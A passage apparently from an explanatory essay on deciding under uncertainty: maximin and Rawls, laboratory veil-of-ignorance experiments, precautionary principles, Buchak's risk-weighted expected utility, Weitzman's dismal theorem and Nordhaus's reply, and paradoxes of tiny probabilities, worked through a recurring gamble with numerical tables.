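She gives up at most 0.6 by making decision 3 and may gain as much as 13. Hubin agrees that this choice is sensible, provided circumstance 1 has more than a negligible probability. Ordinary dominance doesn't need this condition, because a dominant act never has a worse outcome than the alternatives. So even this argument for maximin depends on a rough judgement of how likely circumstance 1 is.

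Hubin also doubts that people value money in this way. Every amount above the minimum would be nearly worthless only if each extra dollar mattered at least as much as all later dollars combined. Most Americans already have more than any reasonable minimum, yet they still care whether a raise is $500 or $5,000. A society probably can't guarantee everyone a minimum so high that people stop caring about having more.

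Even someone who cares mainly about securing a minimum doesn't need maximin to do it. She could discard every act that might fall below the minimum and choose among the rest in some other way. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested choosing the one that maximises utility. Hubin compares an act that yields 5, 6 or 8 with one that yields 4, 22 or 36. If 4 is enough for her, Hare's proposal allows her to consider the second act, but maximin excludes it because its worst outcome is one unit lower.

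When someone doesn't know the minimum she will need, improving her worst outcome becomes more valuable. A defender of maximin might therefore argue that she should make that outcome as good as possible. But the improvement isn't infinitely valuable, so a large enough gain in other outcomes could still outweigh it.

The same problem arises if the person offered the gamble can buy protection. Suppose a hedged version yields 90 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Under maximin she declines it, because −5 is worse than the 0 she gets by declining. But if her real concern is to stay far from U, the hedged version also does that, and it has a higher expected utility than declining whenever the chance of the good state is above 1/19.

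The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defends Rawls on most points, also concedes that maximin is no longer rational when people in the original position compare his principles with a version of average utility that guarantees basic liberties, opportunities and a social minimum. Rawls needed other arguments to show that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

### What groups chose behind a veil

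*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reports a test of what people choose under a rough imitation of the veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports on 98 experiments with students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

Each group had five students, who first read about four principles for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls proposed, or the average income, as Harsanyi proposed. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, or while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A sample problem showed four distributions of yearly household income.

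| | Low class | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 |
| Distribution 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 |
| Distribution 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 |
| Distribution 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |

Distribution 4 has the highest floor. If the classes are equal in size, distribution 1 has the highest average overall, distribution 3 has the highest average among those with a floor of at least $13,000, and distribution 2 has the highest average among those with a gap of at most $15,000.

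The students had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version, each student then made four practice choices for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 of income, and drew lots for an income class. Then the group discussed the principles and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select a distribution from a set the students had not seen, and assigned each student to an income class at random. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

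Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average, and about 78 per cent chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, or floor. The typical floor was between $10,000 and $12,000 at the North American sites and about $20,000 in Poland. One student wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." Others worried that a high floor would weaken the incentive to work.

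Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to draw attention to the worst outcomes. In some sessions they made the low incomes lower and the high incomes higher. In others they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it. The 81 groups include those in these sessions, so hardly anyone chose maximin even then.

The results fit Hare's proposal much better than maximin. Most groups wanted protection against a very bad result, but once they had it, they were willing to accept a somewhat lower floor for a higher average. This doesn't show that they were right. Concerns about fairness and incentives also don't arise in a private gamble, and the sums were too small for any result to be intolerable. The experiments are fairly good evidence that caring about a minimum doesn't commit people to maximin, but weak evidence about how they would treat an outcome like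 U.

### Precaution in public policy

Governments often have to decide whether to restrict an activity before anyone can say how likely it is to do serious harm. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which a government should decide by the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes his proposal, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, a government should follow maximin if Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes it considers are "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

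Gardiner thinks his principle matches people's judgements in clear cases of precaution, such as insurance and climate change. A homeowner who buys insurance pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she couldn't bear. In climate policy, he thinks the principle explains what people are arguing about, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, but he doesn't claim that it settles the policy by itself.

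Insurance is an awkward example because insurers know the odds fairly well. Hare had also used fire insurance as an argument *against* maximin. People insure to rule out a calamity, which is different from making their worst outcome as good as possible. For example, a homeowner who agrees to pay the first $1,000 of any claim in return for a slightly cheaper policy makes their worst outcome worse to save money in every year without a fire.

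Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that no single rule captures precaution, and that several precautionary practices from navigation together match people's judgements better than Gardiner's principle does. Each practice suits a different stage of dealing with a problem, from first meeting it to resolving it, and they can't be ranked as stronger or weaker forms of caution. For instance, a captain who slows down in fog and posts a lookout is taking precautions without comparing the worst outcomes of a fixed list of acts.

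This is a fair criticism of the word "core". It doesn't show that Gardiner's conditions give bad advice where they hold, since a person can take every earlier precaution and still have to choose between accepting and declining. But it is a useful warning against treating refusal as the only cautious act. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, distinguish between abstaining from a risky activity, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and preparing to repair it afterwards. Of these, the two-row table for the gamble includes only abstention.

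### Catastrophes that anyone can invent

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic answers an objection that the philosopher Neil Manson raised in 2002. Manson considered a version of the precautionary principle on which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies preventing an activity. He objected that, for all anyone knows, the precautions might also lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare this to the problem of rival gods for Pascal's wager, since for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid punishment.

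Under maximin, anyone can reverse the person's decision about the gamble by inventing a worse catastrophe. Suppose a salesman says that declining might, through some chain of events that nobody can rule out, leave her at −10,000. Declining now has a worse worst outcome than accepting, so she accepts. A friend then thinks of a way that accepting could leave her at −20,000, so she declines again. If she maximised expected utility, she could let equally far-fetched possibilities cancel, as in the dropped pencil example, but under maximin she has no weights with which to do this.

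If she considers only realistic outcomes, she can ignore both stories. But to call an outcome unrealistic, she has to judge roughly how likely it is, and under the insecure-odds condition she can't say much about that. Turner and Hartzell call a related difficulty the threshold problem. If any hint of harm counts as a threat, every risky activity poses one, but if a threat requires solid evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

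The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes David Resnik's version of the principle, in which he tries to avoid probabilities by asking whether a threat is *plausible*. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a good fit with what we already know. This excludes the stories told by the salesman and the friend. However, Resnik allows that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. A plane crash meets all of these standards, since we know how planes crash and that some do. If plausibility were enough, the New Yorker would again have to turn down Chicago because the plane might crash.

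So the realism condition has to include at least a rough lower limit on likelihood, which can be known even when the odds are insecure. A doctor may be unable to say whether an untested drug has a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of causing a fatal reaction, and still be sure that the chance is not one in a billion. Her set of priors is wide, but it excludes those on which a fatal reaction is extremely unlikely. Hubin's proviso about negligible probabilities requires the same kind of knowledge.

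### Does the gamble meet the conditions?

The gamble meets two of Rawls's conditions, because its odds are unknown and taking it may bring U, which the person can hardly accept. But Rawls also requires that she care little about what she might gain. W is wonderful, and if she would be delighted to get it, it is hard to see how she could meet that condition.

Two people with the same ranking can differ on this point. Suppose a retired woman with a secure pension could stake everything she owns on a chance of a fortune. She is content with S, and a fortune would add little to her life. Suppose also that a patient in constant pain could have an untested operation that may cure her or leave her paralysed. She wants to escape S, and W would transform her life. Rawls's conditions support maximin for the retired woman but not for the patient.

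The difference is clearer with a rough lower limit on the chance of U. Suppose U is worth −1,000 to both of them, and each is sure only that this chance is at least 1 per cent.

| | Value of W | Highest possible expected utility of accepting | Expected utility of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired woman | 1 | −9.01 | 0 |
| Patient | 100 | 89 | 0 |

The retired woman can safely decide by the worst case because declining is better for her at every probability she takes seriously. For the patient, accepting is better if the chance of U is 1 per cent and worse if it is 20 per cent, so if she decides by the worst case alone, she ignores the probability on which her choice depends.

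She could try to meet the conditions by reading one of them differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Aldred's suggestion that caring little about further gains can mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain outweighs them. Her case could then meet that condition even if W is wonderful. But this reading turns Rawls's limited defence into the claim that nothing justifies risking U, and she would have to accept that claim's difficulties, such as letting a tiny difference in risk override any benefit.

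The patient may still have good reasons to decline. Her best estimate of the chance of W may be below 10/11, or her range of estimates may extend so far below it that she prefers to be cautious. These reasons depend on how likely the cure is and how much she wants it, whereas under maximin she would decline without considering either.

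## How much should a remote but extreme loss count?

A person who can put even a rough probability on the good state doesn't have to decide by the worst case alone. She can weigh W against U, but the result depends heavily on how extreme each is. A larger W lowers the break-even probability, and a worse U raises it.

| W | U | Break-even chance of W | Highest acceptable chance of U |
|---|---|---|---|
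| 100 | −1,000 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | −1,000 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 100 | −10,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 100 | −1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

When W is 100 and U is already very bad, making U ten times worse cuts the acceptable chance of it to about a tenth. This matters because people often know that an outcome would be dreadful without knowing how dreadful. Someone who can't say whether U is worth −10,000 or −1,000,000 doesn't know whether she can accept a 1 per cent chance of it or only a 0.01 per cent chance, so even knowing the exact odds might not settle her choice.

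### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

These thresholds assume that she weights each outcome by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) compares two careers. Success as a musician is worth 10 but has a chance of only 0.1. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a chance of 0.99, and failure at either is worth 0. Music has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. But Buchak thinks someone with only one life to live may reasonably prefer a nearly certain modest success to a small chance of a great one.

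Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function *r* that describes the person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. If *p* is the chance of W, the gamble is worth

U + *r*(*p*) × (W − U)

The function runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never falls as *p* rises. If *r*(*p*) is simply *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might use *p*² instead. She then accepts only if *p*² is above 10/11, so *p* must be above about 0.95. At *p* = 0.93, accepting has an expected utility of 23, so she would accept if she maximised expected utility. But its weighted value is −1,000 + 0.8649 × 1,100, or about −49, so under the weighted rule she declines.

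In the squared version, the weighted value is the average of the worse of two independent plays of the gamble, because the chance of getting W both times is *p*².

The same method works for more than two outcomes. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) gives the example of a day at the beach that is worth 2 if it is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The person is sure of 2, with a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more and a 0.4 chance of another 3 beyond that. The expected utility is 2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4. Squaring the two chances lowers the value to 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12.

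Squaring only about doubles the weight of a remote loss. If *q* is the chance of U, its weight becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is slightly less than 2*q*. But a remote prize loses nearly all its weight, because a one in 1,000 chance of W counts as one in a million. When W is a million, the break-even probability therefore rises from about 0.001 to 0.032. Someone who wants to give remote disasters much more than double weight needs a function that drops more steeply just below certainty. In the extreme case, as Weithman (2025) notes in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, *r* is zero for every probability below 1, and the rule becomes maximin.

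Buchak thinks some of these attitudes are unreasonable. For example, someone with a 0.98 chance of success in music who still chose law would be too cautious. But a wide range of attitudes is still permissible, so two reasonable people could agree about *p*, W and U and still disagree about the gamble.

### Plans that are hard to keep

The weighted rule violates Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a state where both acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the chance of W is 0.93, so a person who squares her probabilities declines the gamble. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a benefactor will give her W, and she will choose whether to gamble only if the gift doesn't arrive.

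| Plan | Chance of W | Chance of S | Chance of U | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if there is no gift | 0.986 | 0 | 0.014 | 69 |
| Decline if there is no gift | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 64 |

She now prefers the plan to accept, although the gift would be the same under either plan. Buchak's defenders can reply that the gift changes how risky the plan is as a whole. It reduces the overall chance of U from 7 per cent to 1.4 per cent, which matters to someone who cares about the overall spread of results. Many people do choose this way. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out that most people switch similarly in a pair of choices devised by Allais, though he adds that this may not matter to how people *should* choose.

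If the gift doesn't arrive, she faces the original gamble at 0.93 and declines it, so she abandons her plan even though she foresaw everything that has happened. If she expects this, she should be willing to give up 3 units of utility in advance to have someone bind her to accepting, because 69 − 3 is still more than 64. But she could have had the same gamble without giving up anything by accepting it when the time came. A person who maximises expected utility never has to give up utility to bind herself in this way.

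Buchak says that we should evaluate entire paths of choices instead of each choice in isolation. On that view, the person should plan to accept and then carry out the plan. This avoids the payment, but she then takes a gamble she would refuse if nobody had mentioned a gift. That seems harder to defend than the planning in Elga's example, where someone who has taken the first bet still holds it when she considers the second. Here the gift is gone, and only a 7 per cent chance of U remains. The objection has less force if the gamble is a single offer with no earlier stages.

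Looking at whole paths also reduces the effect of risk avoidance when the same gamble is repeated many times. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 on heads with one that pays $4 either way. People may disagree about a single flip, but a long series of the first kind is almost certain to pay about $5 a flip, so nearly everyone should prefer it. A person who squares her probabilities would also decline one gamble at 0.93 but accept a package of a hundred independent ones, which has a weighted value of roughly 700. This doesn't help if U is death or ruin, because she could not go on to the next gamble.

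### Two reasons to dwell on the worst case

People might give the worst case special attention because they don't trust the odds (ambiguity aversion) or because they give bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known (risk avoidance). *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes these two reasons and shows that either can justify paying more attention to the worst case without ignoring everything else. The article favors risk avoidance as a basis for both Rawls's principle and the precautionary principle, arguing that it correctly identifies which ethical facts should matter to supporters of those principles.

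The gamble helps show why this is plausible. Suppose we obtain good statistics that put the chance of W at 0.93. A person who was cautious only because the odds were unknown now accepts, while a person who squares her probabilities still declines. If her worry was that U is so terrible, the statistics should not remove it, since U is as terrible as before. Ambiguity aversion better explains a different complaint, that she is being asked to rely on a number that no evidence supports.

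She may have both worries. Buchak treats the two attitudes as independent. To combine them, Buchak finds the weighted value of an act on each prior, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. If the chance of W lies between 0.5 and 0.99, accepting has weighted values from −725 to 78, so the decision-maker accepts only if she gives the most favorable prior a weight above 0.90. If she didn't square her probabilities, the threshold would be 0.83.

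Buchak uses the same theory for choices made on behalf of others. She thinks that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, and she concludes that governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. If the theory is applied behind Rawls's veil, with an equal chance of being anyone, it gives a position between Rawls's and Harsanyi's. For example, squaring the probabilities lowers the value of the society with utilities of 40, 30 and 5 from 25 to about 17, still above the equal society's 10. Weithman objects that this approach requires people behind the veil to know how many people each principle would place in each social class, which they could not know.

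### Losses with no known limit

So far U has been one outcome with a fixed utility. In many real gambles, the bad state covers losses of different sizes, and it may be unclear how large they can get. The decision then depends on how quickly the chance of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. If it shrinks slowly, statisticians say the distribution has a fat tail.

Measure losses in units of the smallest one, and suppose that the chance of a loss above *x* is *x*⁻ᵃ. If *a* is 2, a loss above 10 has a chance of one in 100, and a loss above 100 has a chance of one in 10,000. Suppose also that the harm done by a loss of size *x* is *x*ᵏ, so that if *k* is 2, a loss ten times as large does a hundred times the harm. Multiplying harm by probability and adding up over all sizes gives

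expected harm = ∫ *x*ᵏ × *a x*⁻ᵃ⁻¹ d*x*, from 1 to infinity

This equals *a*/(*a* − *k*) if *k* is below *a* and is infinite otherwise. The table shows how much each range of losses adds when *a* is 2.

| Size of loss | Harm grows as *x* | Harm grows as *x*² | Harm grows as *x*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 180 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 4.6 | 1,800 |
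| All sizes | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first case, ignoring losses above 100 barely changes the total. In the second, each range adds as much as the one before, however remote it is. In the third, more remote ranges add more, so the total depends almost entirely on where the decision-maker stops counting.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a problem of this kind. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he guessed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and considered this uncertainty central to the problem.

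Weitzman's "dismal theorem" starts with how much people will be able to consume in the future, after climate damage. Suppose that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve. If we knew how wide the curve was, extreme losses would be so rare that we could safely ignore them. But we have to estimate the width from limited observations. To allow for this, we average over all the widths that the evidence permits, including some very large ones. The resulting distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tail is fat, meaning that the chance of an extreme loss falls only as a power of the loss's size.

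Meanwhile, as consumption approaches zero, the value of each extra unit grows exponentially with the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power, so the amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption has no upper limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them changes this result.

One obvious response is to assume that losses have a limit. Weitzman does this by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Ordinary estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death put the minimum at about 1 per cent of present consumption. If society's survival is worth ten times as much per person, the minimum is about 0.1 per cent. The answer is now finite, but it grows without limit as the value placed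 on survival rises, and nobody knows that value well.

Weitzman suggests that this may make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, since ordinary expected utility already gives people a strong reason to fear unknown risks. But it gives no such reason in the original gamble, where U is fixed at −1,000. Uncertainty about the chance of that loss affects expected utility only through the average, so a person who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent should act as if it were 5 per cent. Weitzman's result holds only if the *size* of the loss is open-ended. He accepts that the problem disappears if we have good prior reasons to think that total losses are limited, as they are for someone who stakes a fixed part of her wealth.

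### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He develops the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Weitzman's assumptions about utility make zero consumption infinitely bad, so they imply that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

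He also argues that the theorem requires either a very fat tail or people who are very averse to risk. To estimate how fat the tail is, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 per cent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. In his simplified version of the theorem, the result holds only if a standard measure of risk aversion is more than one plus this exponent. Even for the worst disasters, that measure would have to be above about 3.4, while Weitzman's own illustration uses 2.

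The person offered the gamble should consider only those extreme losses whose chance depends on whether she accepts. Similarly, if the worst asteroids would destroy us whatever we did, they make the future look worse but give us no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Weitzman had already answered the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He conceded that Nordhaus might be right about how to combine the results of different climate studies, but thought that even a 2 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming would be alarming. He also said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics, and that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models.

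The asteroid example seems decisive against taking the infinite result literally. Nordhaus's historical data are less convincing, because the countries in the sample could trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible in a worldwide collapse. We also can't learn much from past disasters about ones larger than any on record, which was Weitzman's original point. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concludes that there is no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

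### Trading a sure thing for a tiny chance

Remote outcomes can also dominate a decision without fat tails. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She agrees, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

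Any theory must handle this in one of three ways:

- Recklessness: for any sure reward and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite reward so large that a chance of it at that probability is better.
- Timidity: at some point, a slight drop in probability is too high a price for any increase in the reward, however large.
- Intransitivity: each swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

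If timidity is false, she can always find a larger reward that makes up for a slight drop in probability. She can repeat this until the probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the final ticket is better than the first, so recklessness follows.

The same problem arises for losses. A 0.999 chance of something ten times as bad as U seems worse than U for certain, and a 0.999² chance of something a hundred times as bad seems worse again. If we repeat this step enough times, transitivity implies that U for certain is better than a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of some incomprehensibly large loss. So a person who is reckless about losses would choose the outcome she calls unacceptable to avoid a risk too small to notice. Expected utility implies this if utility has no lower limit. For example, a one in a trillion chance of an outcome worth minus two quadrillion has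 an expected utility of −2,000, which is twice as bad as U.

Risk weighting doesn't prevent this. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the weight *r*(*p*) is above zero for any positive probability *p*, so a large enough prize, however unlikely, still outweighs any sure reward. For losses, squaring the probabilities makes the problem slightly worse, because remote disasters then count nearly double.

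### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's wager

Reckless theories face an old puzzle, the St Petersburg game. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A ticket is therefore better than any prize it could pay, and whatever a player won, she would want to exchange it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar game exists for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility, unless the theory violates an even more basic dominance principle.

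Recklessness becomes a bigger problem when rewards can be infinite. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up on Earth. A reckless person has to accept this reasoning. For any sure finite reward, she already prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite one, and an infinite reward is better still. So she prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any sure finite one, unless the infinite reward is proven impossible.

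If losses can be infinite too, any chance of an infinite loss is worse than getting U for certain, however small that chance is. Using a utility of minus infinity to model lexical priority had the same defect. Almost any act might have some remote chance of leading to heaven or hell, so people who reason this way have no clear basis for comparing ordinary acts.

### Putting limits on utility

The most direct way to avoid recklessness is to assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit, which also limits the break-even probability. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000, a person who faces a U of −1,000 should never accept the gamble when the chance of W is below one half. If no outcome could be worse than −10,000, a gamble with a W of 100 is worth accepting whenever the chance of W is above 0.990.

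The drawback of putting limits on value is that very different outcomes near a limit count as almost the same. Beckstead and Thomas describe two coin tosses. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper limit, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

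A lower limit has even stranger results. In the reversed example, one gamble brings 10¹⁰ years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. The other brings 10⁸⁰ years of misery on heads and an hour and one second of happiness on tails. A person near the lower limit would choose the second gamble, accepting vastly longer misery for an even chance of one more happy second. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that each additional year of a bad life matters less as the years accumulate. Their doubt is strongest when U could involve unlimited numbers of people or years. A lower limit is easier to accept in a private gamble, because one person can suffer only so much in an ordinary lifetime.

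Limits on utility can also make distant events relevant to a choice. If the world's total value has an upper limit, the good we could do today depends on how much good has already happened, perhaps in galaxies we can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial because so much good has already happened.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

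In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. A person who follows it ignores the devil's final ticket and Pascal's wager, because the chance of the reward is below her threshold.

The simple version has a serious flaw, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a prize of a random length of happy life between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so she would have to ignore every possible result. They repair the proposal by having her ignore the extreme ends of the distribution instead, except to break ties. If her threshold is one in 100,000, she sets aside the best results with a combined chance below that, does the same with the worst results, and averages the rest.

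Even then, tiny changes in probability near the threshold matter too much, as they did when the lexical rule had a threshold. She also still has to take some gambles she is very unlikely to win, because however large a sure reward is, she must give it up for a big enough prize whose probability is just above the threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, since there will always be cases just above it.

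The philosopher Petra Kosonen objects that discounting violates independence and leaves people open to exploitation through a series of trades, because a small probability can grow as events unfold. Suppose a person ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 and is offered a small fee to accept a two-stage deal. She has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the second stage, which carries a one in 1,000 chance of U. The overall chance of U is one in a million, so she ignores it and takes the fee. If she reaches the second stage, the chance of U is one in 1,000, so she can no longer ignore it. If U is bad enough, she will then pay far more than the fee to get out. She could avoid this by sticking to her original plan, as under Buchak's theory, but she would then knowingly accept a risk that she now considers serious.

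The threshold would also have to be very low. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls probabilities of up to 5 per cent "extremely unlikely", but Quiggin (2018) observes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that this range covers most of the risks people insure against, including car crashes and early death in any given year. With a threshold of 5 per cent, people would ignore these risks and have no reason to take precautions such as wearing a seat belt.

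Neither proposal is much help to a person who doesn't know the odds of the gamble. To ignore U, she would have to know that its chance is below her threshold. If she knows only that the chance of W lies between 0.5 and 0.99, the chance of U is at least 1 per cent, far too high to ignore. If she knows nothing about the odds, the chance of U might be one in a trillion or one in two. A lower limit on utility can stop U from being worse than −1,000, but at that value she still needs the chance of W to be above 10/11, and she doesn't know whether it is.

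## What if refusing is also a gamble, or the choice can wait?

Every threshold so far assumes that declining is safe, which isn't true for a patient with a serious illness. Someone who can postpone her decision also has a third option that the two-row table leaves out.

### When declining isn't safe

Suppose an operation has the usual stakes, with a cure worth 100 and death worth −1,000, and that leaving the illness untreated is worth −950 to the patient. Putting −950 in place of S, the break-even chance of success is

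(−950 + 1,000) / (100 + 1,000) = 50/1,100 ≈ 0.045

With a safe status quo, the break-even chance of success was 0.91. The operation is still as dangerous, but she can now lose only 50 units of utility by choosing it over declining. Her ignorance of the odds matters much less too. If the chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.99, operating has an expected utility of at least −450, so it beats declining on every prior in that range.

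The −950 for declining could itself be an average. Suppose the untreated illness kills her with probability *d* and otherwise clears up, leaving her at S. Declining then has an expected utility of −1,000*d*, and the break-even chance of success is (1 − *d*) × 10/11. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding U would compare the two chances of death and choose surgery only if its chance of success was above 1 − *d*.

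| Chance that the untreated illness kills | Success needed under expected utility | Success needed under lexical priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.682 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The more dangerous declining is, the closer the two rules come, because most of what she cares about is surviving either way.

The classical rules change their answers too. If she has no probabilities for the operation or the illness, she faces four states.

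| | Works, illness mild | Works, illness fatal | Fails, illness mild | Fails, illness fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | W | W | U | U |
| Decline | S | U | S | U |

Both acts have U as their worst outcome, so she is indifferent under maximin. Leximin breaks the tie in favor of operating because W is better than S. Laplace's rule also favors operating, which scores −450 against −500 for declining. So does minimax regret, since her largest regret is 1,000 if she operates and 1,100 if she declines. At the original stakes she would have declined under all of these rules. If a slow death from the illness were even slightly worse than death on the operating table, maximin would favor the operation as well.

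Bewley's inertia rule can still lead her to decline the operation. Suppose the operation's chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.99, and the illness's chance of killing her if she declines is between 0.3 and 0.9. Under the priors least favorable to the operation, having it is worth −450 and declining is worth −300. The rule keeps the status quo unless the alternative is better under every prior, so she declines. Under maxmin she compares the worst case of each option, −450 and −900, and has the operation. The inertia rule gives special weight to doing nothing, which is hard to justify when doing nothing may kill her.

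### Precaution on both sides

Policies on risk face the same difficulty. A strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation of an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, leaving things alone and every measure in between all create risks, so the principle forbids them all.

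Drug approval is one of the areas he has in mind. When an agency considers a new drug, nobody can show that any of the agency's choices is safe. If it approves the drug, patients may be exposed to an unknown side effect. If it refuses, some patients may die of the disease, and if it orders another trial, some may die before the trial ends.

Sunstein argues that many people still find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new activity might take away and overlook what it might have given them. They tend to think of nature as benign, and dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, distract them from others, such as heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome is, neglect how likely it is, and miss the side effects of regulation itself. Any of these habits could lead a person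 to write S in both cells of the bottom row without checking.

The argument works only against the strong form. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This weaker form doesn't forbid everything, since it covers only cost-effective measures. But it gives little guidance, and Stefánsson suspects that in theoretical terms it is "nothing but a truism".

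Defenders of precaution have also replied that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to avoid drilling offshore oil wells. Drilling could bring catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. If that is true, the choice is easy, but someone has to examine the risks of both options to find out. Sunstein asks regulators only to take this wider view, and he offers no replacement rule.

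Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes removes the far-fetched dangers of both accepting and refusing, but it doesn't help when both carry a realistic danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Per Sandin proposes that people do what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. Sandin thinks this avoids paralysis because no cautious person would adopt a policy that defeats itself. That seems right, but it leaves open how the cautious person decides.

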